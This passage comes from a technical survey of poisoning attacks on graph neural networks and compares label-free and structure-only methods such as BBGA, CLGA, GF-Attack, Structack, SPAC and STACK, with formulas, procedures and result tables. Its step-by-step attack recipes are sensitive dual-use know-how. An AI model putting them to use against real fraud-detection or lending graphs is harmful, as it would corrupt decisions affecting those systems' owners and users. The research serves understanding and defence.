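| Liu and colleagues (2022) and Liu and colleagues (2023) | 9.5 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
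| Han and colleagues | 2.5 | – | – |
| Yoon and colleagues | 8.0 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Peng and Xu | 3.8 | 7.0 | 11.7 |

The reported damage from Meta-Self varies almost fourfold. Yoon and colleagues also found GraD slightly weaker than Meta-Self, while GraD's inventors found it far stronger. Some of this disagreement comes from using different versions of the Citeseer graph. The 2023 GraD experiments used the full graph, where a 5% edge budget allows 236 edits, while Han and Yoon used its largest connected part, where it allows 183. But Han's and Yoon's results for Meta-Self still differ by more than five points, so differences in code, settings or data splits must matter too.

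MetaDist's top ranking also depends on which attacks Peng and Xu compared it with. They did not test the attack of Han and colleagues, which took 17.6 points off a GCN on Cora, two more than MetaDist did in its own paper. On Citeseer and Polblogs, MetaDist's reported damage is clearly greater. Meta-Self's results vary so much between laboratories that a two-point gap between separate papers does not show which attack is stronger on Cora.

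## Attacks that work without labels

Metattack and its successors need some true labels, which outsiders such as a bank's customers may not have. An attacker who sees the edges and features can guess the classes by clustering the nodes. Other attacks don't use classes and damage the nodes' representations or the matrix that spreads features through the graph.

### BBGA: clusters in place of classes

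In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) kept Metattack's gradient but replaced the labels with clusters. Their attack, BBGA, uses all edges and features but no true labels, and the attacker does not know which nodes the owner will train on.

Not knowing the training nodes matters more than it might seem. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, a GCN trained on the nodes that the attacker had expected scored 55.9%. Zhan and Pei then trained the GCN on the validation nodes instead, which owners normally reserve for tuning, and it scored 80.5%. Metattack had concentrated its edits around the wrong nodes. BBGA therefore tries to spread its edits over the whole graph:

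1. Group the nodes by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix to place similar nodes close together. Treat each group as a class.
2. Train a linear two-layer GCN on these pseudo-labels, using randomly chosen training nodes.
3. Split the nodes into five parts. For each part $V_i$, train the surrogate on that part for 100 steps and compute the meta-gradient of its loss on the other four.
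4. Add up the five resulting scores for each pair of nodes, and discard the half of the pairs whose scores vary most.
5. Flip the best remaining pair and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The objective for each part is the cross-entropy on the nodes outside it,

$$\mathcal{L}^{i}_{atk} = \mathcal{L}(V \setminus V_i,\, \hat{C}_i)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ holds the classes that a GCN trained on $V_i$ predicts for those nodes. The attacker wants this loss to be high for all five parts, so an edit that hurts only one possible training set scores badly.

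Clusters can replace labels because the surrogate learns the same boundaries whether a group is called "genetics" or "group 3". On Cora, papers on one topic share vocabulary and cite each other, so the clusters should roughly match the topics. In a lending network, customers might instead cluster by city, with defaulters in every city. BBGA would then choose edits that make the surrogate confuse the cities, and the bank's predictions of who will default might hardly get worse. Zhan and Pei choose the clustering settings using a score that is higher for compact, well-separated groups, which would not reveal this problem.

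They compared BBGA with random insertions and with versions of DICE and Metattack that use the same kind of pseudo-labels. These are the GCN's error rates in percent at their smallest and largest budgets:

| Attack | Cora 20% | Cora 80% | Citeseer 20% | Citeseer 80% | Cora-ML 20% | Cora-ML 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3 | 32.7 | 27.3 | 33.7 | 24.8 | 47.7 |
| DICE with clusters | 21.4 | 33.1 | 27.9 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
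| Metattack with clusters | 22.6 | 32.7 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 28.1 | 46.9 |
| BBGA | 23.9 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 60.4 |

BBGA is the strongest attack in every column, but its lead is small at 20%. On Cora, its 1,013 edits produced only 2.6 points more error than the same number of random insertions. Pseudo-labels alone clearly aren't enough, since Metattack with clusters was no better than random insertions on Citeseer at 20% or on Cora at 80%. The five-way split seems to matter more than the filter in step 4, because BBGA lost more strength when Zhan and Pei used one randomly chosen part per edit instead of all five than when they removed the filter.

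The budgets are also far larger than the usual 5%, and Zhan and Pei report no error rate for the clean graph. The attacks may have done less damage because all of them, including the random one, could only connect nodes with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.01. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. For papers with short word lists, this threshold mainly rules out links between papers with no words in common. Such links might do the most harm, but a simple filter would remove them.

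### CLGA: making nodes hard to tell apart

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, avoid guessing the classes. Their attack, CLGA, builds on contrastive learning, which trains a GNN without labels. The training procedure makes two altered views of the graph by randomly dropping edges and hiding features. The GNN learns to give each node similar representations in both views and to keep different nodes apart. For node $i$ in the first view, the loss is

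$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z'_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i, z'_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i}\left(e^{s(z_i, z_j)/\tau} + e^{s(z_i, z'_j)/\tau}\right)}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the representations in the two views, $s$ is their cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The total also includes the same loss with the views swapped.

Take a graph of three nodes with $\tau = 0.4$. If a node's two representations have a similarity of 0.9 and its similarity to every other representation is 0.1, its loss is 0.43. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 1.23. CLGA looks for edge flips that increase the total loss. It reads edges and features, and works as follows:

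1. Train a contrastive model on the graph as edited so far.
2. Draw several pairs of random views, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both adjacency matrices in each pair.
3. Add up all these gradients.
4. Flip the edge with the largest gradient in the right direction, exclude it from later rounds and return to step 1.

Adding the gradients from the two views removes some noise. If the random alteration drops an edge from only one view, the mismatch can give that edge large gradients with opposite signs in the two views, which largely cancel when added. An edge that matters in the original graph is more likely to have gradients with the same sign in both views.

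CLGA retrains the model after every edge flip, but treats the trained weights as fixed when it computes the gradient. The gradient therefore leaves out how flipping an edge changes the weights, and that effect accounted for most of Metattack's damage on Cora-ML.

In the main test, the victim was also a contrastive model, and a logistic regression trained on its representations predicted the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The third attack, from Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), uses only the graph's edges.

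| Attack | Cora 5% | Cora 10% | Citeseer 5% | Citeseer 10% | Polblogs 5% | Polblogs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 69.3 | 61.7 | 39.9 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| DICE | 76.4 | 72.4 | 57.7 | 52.5 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 77.1 | 76.7 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| CLGA | 71.9 | 68.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 |

CLGA comes within three points of Metattack on Cora at 5%, but is 19 points behind on Citeseer. It beats Metattack on Polblogs, although that dataset has no features, so each blog was given 32 random numbers instead.

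CLGA is not designed to attack GCNs trained with labels, so they are a harder test. On Cora, such a GCN's accuracy was 78.6% after CLGA changed 1% of the edges, 77.7% at 5% and 76.9% at 10%. Metattack reduced accuracy to 78.3%, 73.0% and 63.3% for the same shares of edges. Zhang and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy, but the GCN scored 82.4% after Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack changed 1% of the edges, so CLGA probably lowered accuracy by about five points at 5%.

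One possible reason ten times as many edits added so little is that the contrastive loss treats every pair of nodes as different, even when they share a class. An edit that makes two genetics papers indistinguishable raises the loss, but a classifier can still label both as genetics. The substitute should work best when the features and neighbours that identify a node also reveal its class, and worse when the class depends on a small part of the data. For example, if one field among hundreds reveals that an account is fraudulent, most of the differences CLGA obscures are irrelevant to the fraud model.

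An attack that ignores classes can damage several tasks at once. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, CLGA reduced the victim model's AUC for predicting missing links to 0.842, compared with 0.850 under Metattack. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a real link above a false one. *Robust Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Restoration* (2023) found that CLGA also made a contrastive model worse at clustering nodes.

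An attack can use a contrastive loss and still need labels. The Metacon attacks of Yoon and colleagues, for example, train their surrogate model on true labels.

### GF-Attack: letting the noise through

GF-Attack does not train a surrogate at all. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, start from the fact that a linear GNN multiplies the features by two things, a graph filter and the learned weights. The weights depend on labels, but the filter depends only on the edges. For a linear GCN with $K$ layers, they write the filter as

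$$(N + I)^K, \qquad N = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees.

Apart from a scaling by degree, each eigenvector of $N$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ assigns a number to every node such that the average over a node's neighbours is $\lambda$ times the node's own number. Neighbours therefore have similar numbers when $\lambda$ is close to 1 and opposite numbers when it is close to −1. The filter multiplies each of these patterns by $(\lambda + 1)^K$, so a GCN keeps what neighbours have in common and suppresses their differences. With two layers, a pattern with $\lambda = 0.9$ is multiplied by 3.61 and one with $\lambda = -0.9$ by 0.01.

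GF-Attack tries to let the suppressed patterns through. Chang and colleagues argue that a few patterns can describe good representations well, so an attacker should increase the part that those patterns do not capture. They derive an upper bound on that part and maximise

$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n} (\lambda'_i + 1)^{2K} \cdot \sum_{i=T+1}^{n} \left\lVert u_i^\top X \right\rVert^2$$

where $u_i$ are the eigenvectors, $\lambda'_i$ are the eigenvalues after an edit, in descending order, and both sums cover the 128 lowest.

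The attacker computes the eigenvectors once, then scores a possible flip between the target and every other node. Recomputing the eigenvalues for each candidate would take too long, so GF-Attack estimates them. If the attacker adds an edge between nodes $a$ and $b$, the estimate is

$$\lambda' \approx \lambda + 2u_a u_b - \lambda\,(u_a^2 + u_b^2)$$

with $u$ now solving $Au = \lambda Du$ and scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$. Suppose $\lambda$ is −0.5 and the target's entry is 0.2. Linking the target to a node with entry 0.1 raises $\lambda$ to −0.435, while a node with entry −0.1 lowers it to −0.515. With two layers, the first edge increases the pattern's contribution to the score from 0.063 to 0.102, and the second reduces it to 0.055. After adding up the contributions of all 128 patterns, the attacker makes the flip with the highest score.

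Chang and colleagues describe GF-Attack as using both edges and features. But the second sum in their objective uses the eigenvectors of the clean graph, so it is the same for every candidate edge. The features therefore multiply every score by the same number, which cannot change the ranking. As the formula is written, an attacker could choose the same edges without seeing any features.

GF-Attack is a targeted attack, and in the main experiments it could flip only one edge per target. A GCN retrained on the altered graph lost 5.6 points of accuracy on Cora, 8.5 on Citeseer and 7.1 on PubMed. The best competing method on each graph lowered accuracy by 4.1, 5.4 and 5.6 points, and random flips lowered it by at most 2.0. Chang and colleagues derived the objective for evasion, but poisoning did more damage than evasion, which lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4.8 points on Cora and 4.1 on Citeseer.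 The attacker also does not need to know how many layers the victim model has. In tests on Citeseer against models with two to five layers, edits computed for $K = 5$ usually did the most damage.

GF-Attack relies on homophily. When neighbours tend to share a class, the patterns that the graph filter suppresses are mostly noise, so letting them through should hurt the victim model. On a heterophilic graph, the differences between neighbours may reveal the class, so GF-Attack could even help the model. This prediction is untested, because none of the experiments on BBGA, CLGA and GF-Attack used a heterophilic graph.

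### RIDA: attacking with gaps in the features

An attacker may also be missing some features, for example because users hide parts of their profiles. *RIDA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a global attack for this case. The attack is informed, since the attacker sees every edge and has the labels of 10% of the nodes. The victim still trains on the complete features.

The experiments removed 10% or 30% of the features from 70% or 90% of the nodes, so between 7% and 27% of all feature values were missing. Yu and colleagues are inconsistent about which percentages refer to nodes and which to features, but the share of missing values is the same either way.

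RIDA first makes sure that "unknown" differs from "absent". It sets missing values to 0 and rescales each known value $x$ to $0.9x + 0.1$. A word that a paper does not contain becomes 0.1, a word that it does contain becomes 1, and an unknown entry stays at 0. RIDA then fills the gaps from the surrounding nodes by repeating

$$X^{(k)} = \lambda N X^{(k-1)} + (1 - \lambda) X^{(k-1)}$$

for 8 steps on Citeseer and 16 on Cora and Cora-ML. Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight that starts near 0.1, or 0.2 on Cora-ML, and shrinks slightly with each step. RIDA mixes in less from the neighbours when a node's features have drifted away from their original values or changed sharply since the previous step. A paper with unknown words gradually takes on the vocabulary of the papers around it, which again assumes that neighbours are similar.

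A classifier trained on the filled-in features and the known labels then guesses the remaining labels. From there RIDA works much like Meta-Self. These are the accuracies of a GCN victim in percent, with 5% of the edges changed:

| Attack | Citeseer, 7% missing | Citeseer, 27% | Cora, 7% | Cora, 27% | Cora-ML, 7% | Cora-ML, 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.8 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
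| Meta-Self | 68.6 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Metattack variant, gaps filled with averages | 69.4 | 71.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| RIDA | 66.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 |

With 27% of the values missing, RIDA still lowers the GCN's accuracy by more than three points on every graph. Meta-Self loses most of its effect on Citeseer but matches RIDA on Cora-ML. Replacing each missing value with the average over all nodes works poorly, and on Citeseer it left the GCN slightly more accurate than with no attack.

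RIDA's lead probably comes from its guessed labels. RIDA also uses a small share of the filled-in features when it chooses edges, but leaving them out barely changed the result on Cora with 7% missing (79.7% instead of 79.6%). In the same setting, RIDA's classifier misclassified 15.8% of Cora's nodes, while the model that supplied the Metattack variant's guesses misclassified 47.5%. That second figure looks too high for so little missing data, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain part of RIDA's lead.

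Yu and colleagues found that RIDA works better than other attacks when feature values are missing. They did not run it with complete features, so their results don't show how much the missing values weaken it. An owner who hides a quarter of the feature values is unlikely to stop an attack, though hiding most of them might have a larger effect.

### Label-free attacks since 2025

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 extend these ideas, but none of those described here clearly outperforms BBGA, CLGA or GF-Attack at poisoning node classification. *VGFL-SA* (2025) uses contrastive learning to attack models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. The experiments compared it with only two other label-free methods, random edits and an older attack called UNEAttack, and it beat them only on some measures.

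An attacker targeting link prediction can use the graph's edges as labels. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, compute a meta-gradient from the model's errors in reconstructing the graph. With budgets of 1% to 5%, their global attack did slightly more damage than CLGA. In targeted tests on Cora with a 1% budget, their method made the model predict a chosen false link in all 20 attempts, but hid an existing link in only 45% of attempts. They assume the attacker can see the node labels, although the attack's loss does not use them. The advantage over CLGA may not carry over to node classification, where the edges are not the labels.

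Other recent attacks aim directly at the nodes' representations. *Devil's Hand* connects a fake node to each target and gives the fake node features as unlike the target's as possible. The attack poisons systems in which users add noise to their data for privacy. *PEANUT* looks for connections that change the representations as much as possible, and it does so without computing gradients.

Some attacks that sound similar still need labels. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) uses a surrogate's predictions only for nodes whose labels are missing. *Blackknife* (2026), an evasion attack, trains its surrogate on the known labels of some target nodes, although it sends no queries to the victim.

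## Attacks that see only the edges

BBGA and CLGA need every node's features. An attacker who has only a list of edges cannot compare features or train a surrogate on them, but can still compute one part of the victim model, the matrix $\hat{A}$. This matrix sets the weight a GCN gives each neighbour when it updates a node. It depends only on the edges, and training does not change it. The attacker can therefore work out where a false edge would carry the most weight without knowing the features of the nodes it joins.

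### How much weight a false edge carries

Hussain and colleagues derive this weight as the basis for Structack. They remove the nonlinearities from a GCN with $K$ layers, which reduces the representations to $\hat{A}^K X$. They then ask how much the final representation of node $u$ changes when the original features of its neighbour $w$ change. With one layer, the answer is the matrix entry

$$\hat{A}_{uw} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}}$$

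where $d$ is a node's degree, with the loop included. An edge between two nodes of degree 2 has a weight of 1/2. Between two nodes of degree 50, the weight is only 1/50.

With more layers, the features of $w$ can reach $u$ by several routes, some of which use a loop to stay at a node for one step. Each step multiplies the signal by the weight of the edge it crosses. A node in the middle of a route appears in two of these weights, so it contributes a factor of $1/d$, while each end contributes only a square root:

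$$\frac{\partial h_u^{(K)}}{\partial h_w^{(0)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}} \sum_{\text{routes}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_{K-1}$ are the nodes between the two ends of a route. In a two-layer GCN, if $u$ and $w$ share no neighbours, the signal can only stay at $w$ for one layer and then cross the edge to $u$, or cross first and then stay at $u$. The sum is therefore $1/d_u + 1/d_w$.

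Suppose an attacker joins two papers that have one citation each. Both papers now have degree 3, counting the loop and the new edge, and the influence of one on the other is $\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.22$. If both papers end up with degree 50 instead, the influence is $\frac{1}{50} \cdot \frac{2}{50} = 0.0008$. The two cases differ by a factor of 17 after one layer and almost 280 after two.

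The derivation shows how strongly the features of $w$ reach $u$, but not whether they cause wrong predictions. It also leaves out the learned weights, which poisoning changes.

### Why distant nodes make bad neighbours

A false edge does little harm if it joins two nodes of the same class, such as two genetics papers. An attacker who can't see the labels needs another sign that two nodes belong to different classes, and Hussain and colleagues use distance, the length of the shortest path between them. Most real networks contain communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. A GCN makes neighbouring nodes more alike, which works well when a community shares a class and similar features. Nodes in the same community tend to be a few steps apart, so an edge between distant nodes probably joins two communities.

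They tested both ideas on the first five graphs in the benchmark table, from Cora to PubMed. They added 5% more edges to each graph and trained an ordinary nonlinear GCN on the result. To test degree, they sorted the nodes into ten equal groups, from least to most connected. Then, for each pair of groups in turn, they added all the new edges between randomly chosen members of the two. Accuracy was lower when the edges joined low-degree nodes than when they joined high-degree nodes.

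To test distance, they picked a random node for each new edge and sorted all the nodes into ten groups by their distance from it. In one run they always linked the chosen node to a node in the nearest group, in the next run to one in the second-nearest group, and so on. Accuracy was lower when the edges went to more distant groups.

The degree experiment adds many edges to few nodes. On Cora, each group has about 248 nodes, so adding 253 edges within the lowest-degree group gives each node two false neighbours on average. Many of these nodes probably had only one or two real neighbours. An attacker who spreads the same number of edges over more nodes could therefore get a different result.

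Low-degree nodes are also more vulnerable to targeted attacks. When Ngo and colleagues chose high-degree targets on PubMed, the average misclassification rate of one-edge attacks on a GCN fell by about 23%.

### Structack: choose the quiet nodes, then pair them off

Structack turns the two findings into a procedure. For a budget of $k$ edges, it works like this:

1. Rank all nodes by centrality, a measure of how important a node's position in the network is, and take the $2k$ lowest.
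2. Put the lower half of these nodes in one set and the upper half in another.
3. Pair each node in one set with a node in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible.
4. Add an edge between the nodes in each pair.

Suppose the budget is two edges and the four least central nodes are P, Q, R and S. The attacker uses distance as the measure of dissimilarity, and the number of steps between the nodes is:

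| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 2 | 6 |

Joining the most distant pair first would link P to S and leave Q with R, only two steps away, for a total distance of 9. Structack instead links P to R and Q to S, because these two fairly distant pairs have a larger total of 11.

Degree is the simplest measure of centrality. Hussain and colleagues also tried four others, including PageRank, which ranks a node highly if a random walker would often visit it. For similarity, they tried distance, the density of links between the two nodes' communities, and Katz similarity, which counts all paths between two nodes and gives short ones more weight. Adding random choice as an option for each step made 24 versions of the attack. The seven best did not differ significantly, so an attacker can pick one that takes little computation.

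The choice of nodes mattered more than how they were paired. Selecting nodes by degree or PageRank and then linking them at random beat several versions that used a non-random measure for both steps. This makes sense on a graph with many classes. If Cora's seven classes were equal in size, six out of seven random pairs would already join different classes, so careful pairing could improve little.

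The published procedure does not cover dense graphs where the attack must use some nodes more than once. On Polblogs, for example, a 5% budget allows 835 edges, which would need 1,670 different nodes, but the graph has only 1,222.

Structack uses no features or labels. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, it did nearly as much damage on most graphs as informed attacks did and needed far less computing, but its edits were easier to notice.

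### What Structack takes for granted

Structack's choice of low-degree nodes is based on the factor $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$, so it depends on how the victim model scales its inputs. If the model takes a plain average, each neighbour of $u$ has a weight of $1/d_u$, and low-degree nodes are still the best ends for a false edge because each end receives the other's features. But if the model adds up neighbours' features without scaling, every edge has a weight of 1 and the derivation gives no reason to choose one node over another. Hussain and colleagues left other forms of scaling to future work.

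The pairing step depends on homophily, because on a heterophilic graph a link to a distant community may be no more misleading than the links the node already has.

Structack also assumes that the attacker can see the whole graph and add an edge between any two nodes. The nodes it picks usually belong to other people, so in a lending network, a customer would have to create loans between hundreds of strangers. Hussain and colleagues concede that real attackers might not have this ability, but they also grant it to the informed attacks in their comparison.

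### Poisoning node embeddings

Structack uses two rules of thumb about single edges. Other structure-only attacks measure how an edit changes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the whole graph. In GF-Attack's analysis, these eigenvalues determine how strongly a GCN passes on each pattern in the features, so changing them changes what the model can learn.

*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018, published in 2019) used eigenvalues to attack DeepWalk, a model that uses no node features. DeepWalk takes random walks through a graph and gives each node a list of numbers, called an embedding. Nodes that often appear close together on the walks get similar embeddings, which an ordinary classifier can use to predict the nodes' classes.

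The attacker wants the embeddings to be poor after retraining but cannot compute a gradient through randomly drawn walks. Earlier work offered a way round this by showing that DeepWalk in effect compresses a fixed matrix, which anyone can compute from the edges. The best compression to $K$ numbers per node leaves an error of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ are the singular values of that matrix in descending order. Each singular value measures the strength of one pattern in the matrix, and the compression keeps only the $K$ strongest. The attacker can therefore tell how good the retrained embeddings would be without training anything.

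To score an edit, Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate the new eigenvalues with the formula that GF-Attack later used, and derive the error from them. This requires leaving out a logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix, but the estimated error still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true error over 20,000 possible edits on Cora-ML (which they call Cora). The attacker scores a random sample of 20,000 missing edges and adds the best. For deletions, the attacker scores nearly all the existing edges.

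Adding about 1,000 edges to Polblogs, an increase of 6%, lowered the classifier's performance by more than 23%. On Cora-ML, the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the strongest simple rule. It still did some damage when half of the nodes were off limits.

The results on GCNs are much less convincing. On Cora-ML, the attack lowered a GCN's F1 score by 3.3% when it deleted 250 edges, but by only 2.3% when it deleted 500. A simple rule that deletes the most central edges lowered the score by 6.3% with 250 deletions. The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right.

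Bojchevski and Günnemann also looked at the 1,000 edges their attack ranked highest on Cora-ML. They concluded that a simple rule based on degree could not find these edges, which involved nodes of low, medium and high degree. Structack's results do not contradict this, because DeepWalk and a GCN use edges in different ways.

The main attack uses neither features nor labels. A targeted version needs labels, because it trains a classifier on the clean embeddings and looks for edits that push the target node away from its true class. When allowed three more edits than the target had edges, it caused 78% of target nodes to be misclassified on average, compared with 34% for random edits. Low-degree nodes were again the easiest to get misclassified.

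*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also attacks DeepWalk by adding or removing edges, but its goal is to make DeepWalk and a similar model, LINE, predict the wrong links.

### SPAC: moving the eigenvalues as far as possible

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, apply the idea directly to GCNs. Their attack, SPAC, uses the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, which lie between 0 and 2. The attacker looks for the edits that maximise the spectral distance

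$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)^2}$$

between the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the clean graph and the eigenvalues $\lambda'_i$ of the edited one, with both lists in ascending order.

A graph of four nodes with the edges A–B and C–D has the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate piece. Adding the edge B–C joins the pieces and changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, a spectral distance of about 0.71. In a larger graph, eigenvalues close to zero indicate clusters with few links between them, and false links between the clusters raise those eigenvalues.

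SPAC searches for edits the same way PGD does. A faster version, SPAC-approx, tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues. On an artificial graph with clear clusters, SPAC added edges between clusters and removed edges within them. DICE makes the same kinds of edit, but SPAC found them without labels.

Both harmful and helpful changes can increase the spectral distance. Removing links between clusters, for example, moves the eigenvalues but should help a GCN on a homophilous graph. SPAC probably avoids such edits because the lowest eigenvalues of a well-clustered graph are already near zero and can rise much further than they can fall.

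Lin and colleagues trained a GCN on each poisoned graph, using 20 labelled nodes per class, then tested it on the clean graph. The error rates, in percent, therefore measure only the damage to the learned weights. The attacks could change 5% of the edges. BlogCatalog is a social network with 5,196 users.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
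| Random | 18.9 | 30.9 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| GF-Attack | 19.5 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 33.4 |
| SPAC-approx | 21.5 | 32.2 | 22.0 | 45.4 |
| SPAC | 22.2 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 47.8 |

SPAC raises the error rate by about four percentage points on Cora and Citeseer. It beats DICE on three of the four graphs, although DICE uses true labels. SPAC raises the error rate by 20 points on BlogCatalog, but a 5% budget there allows more than 8,500 edits, compared with 263 on Cora. As an evasion attack, it raises the error rate on BlogCatalog only to 35.4%.

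The version of SPAC in the table uses no features or labels. Lin and colleagues also add the spectral distance to the attack losses of PGD, MinMax and Metattack. The resulting informed attacks need both features and labels.

### STACK: an attack for an unknown model

SPAC assumes that the victim is a GCN. Xu and colleagues wanted an attack that would work whatever the model, and they called it STACK, short for "strict black-box attack". They write the matrix that spreads information through the graph as

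$$S = D^{-\alpha} A D^{-1+\alpha}$$

with loops included in $A$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1/2 gives the GCN's matrix $\hat{A}$, while setting it to 1 gives a plain average over neighbours, which also describes a random walk. The attacker does not know $\alpha$, but the eigenvalues of $S$ are the same for every $\alpha$. STACK therefore looks for edits that maximise

$$\left| \sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda'_i)^{2k}} - \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^{2k}} \right|$$

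where $k$ is the number of steps that information travels. This is a lower bound on how much the matrix $S^k$ itself changes.

Xu and colleagues used $k = 1$ in their experiments, and in that case the objective has a simple meaning. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared entries, so

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \sum_{u,v} \hat{A}_{uv}^2 = \sum_{u,v} \frac{A_{uv}}{d_u d_v}$$

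The terms on the right are the squares of the edge weights in Structack's derivation. Linking two nodes of degree 2, each with one neighbour of degree 5, lowers the sum by 0.19. Linking two nodes of degree 50 whose neighbours all have degree 5 lowers it by only 0.015. An attacker who adds edges with this objective should therefore also prefer low-degree nodes. The objective doesn't include distance or communities, so STACK at $k = 1$ resembles Structack's selection step without the careful pairing.

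STACK samples 20,000 candidate edits, estimates the eigenvalues each would produce and makes the edit with the highest score. It updates its estimates before choosing the next edit, and recomputes the exact eigenvalues when the errors grow too large. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack scores every edit on the clean graph, so it ignores how one edit changes the effect of another.

The table shows how much a GCN's macro-F1 score, the average F1 score across all classes, fell after changes to 10% of the edges. The figures are percentages, and a higher figure means a stronger attack. Telecom is a network of 34,210 phone users built from China Telecom's call logs, and the task is to find fraudsters.

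| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Highest combined degree first | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GF-Attack | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| STACK without updates | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| STACK | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

STACK is the strongest attack in the table on all four graphs, and a good part of its lead comes from updating between edits. Choosing edges between high-degree nodes always worked worse than choosing at random, which supports Structack's theory. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did almost no damage, so edits that ruin DeepWalk embeddings seem to do little harm to a GCN.

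The damage is still modest for the number of edits. On Telecom, the attacker changed more than 18,000 edges to lower the score by 4.2%. On Cora-ML, tripling the budget from 5% to 15% of the edges raised the loss only from 4.3% to 6.4%.

On three of the four graphs, scores fell more for models that don't use node features. On Citeseer, STACK lowered the score of node2vec, a relative of DeepWalk, by 9.3%, compared with 4.0% for the GCN. The GCN probably lost less because it can still use a node's own features when its neighbours are misleading. However, random changes alone lowered node2vec's score by 7.5%, so most of its loss did not require carefully chosen changes.

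STACK itself reads only the edges, but an optional extension combines its objective with Nettack's and needs the features.

### Structure in the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks use the graph's structure but usually use other information too. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) groups nodes by their orbits, the positions they occupy in small patterns of edges, such as the end or the middle of a chain. It combines these groups with gradients from a surrogate model, so it does not rely on structure alone. In Ngo and colleagues' one-edit poisoning test on Cora, GOttack made the GCN misclassify 33.3% of the targets, almost the same share as Nettack.

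Ngo and colleagues also designed a deliberately simple attack, L¹D-RND, which uses no gradients or surrogate model. It uses nodes' degrees and features to choose which ones to connect, and it made the model misclassify 15.5% of the targets in the same test. On the heterophilic graph Chameleon, it was the best of the seven attacks in 7 of 15 evasion tests but in only 2 of 15 poisoning tests.

*PEANUT* uses eigenvectors, but it is an evasion attack that adds nodes to a finished model's input and relies on the model's outputs.

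*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, 2026) studies changes to features and finds that the attacker should spread them in proportion to degree. This differs from Structack's advice because Structack adds edges instead of changing features. Take a hub of degree 50 whose neighbours all have degree 2. It passes its features to each neighbour with a weight of 1/10, which adds up to 4.9 over 49 neighbours. A node of degree 2 with one such neighbour passes on a total of 0.5. Changing a hub's features therefore has a larger total effect, whereas an attacker who adds one edge wants that edge to carry as much weight as possible. Mafi's attack also needs the victim model's trained weights to decide which features to change.

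## How much damage features and labels add

An attacker who can see only the edges has to rely on clues such as degree and distance. To measure how much this limits the damage, Hussain and colleagues compared Structack with informed attacks on the same five graphs, with the same 5% budget and an ordinary GCN as the victim. They split each graph at random five times, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They trained the GCN five times on every poisoned graph, each time from different random starting weights.

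The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent. For Structack, it includes the weakest and the strongest of the seven versions tested on each graph.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.90 | 83.44 | 85.11 | 94.66 | 86.51 |
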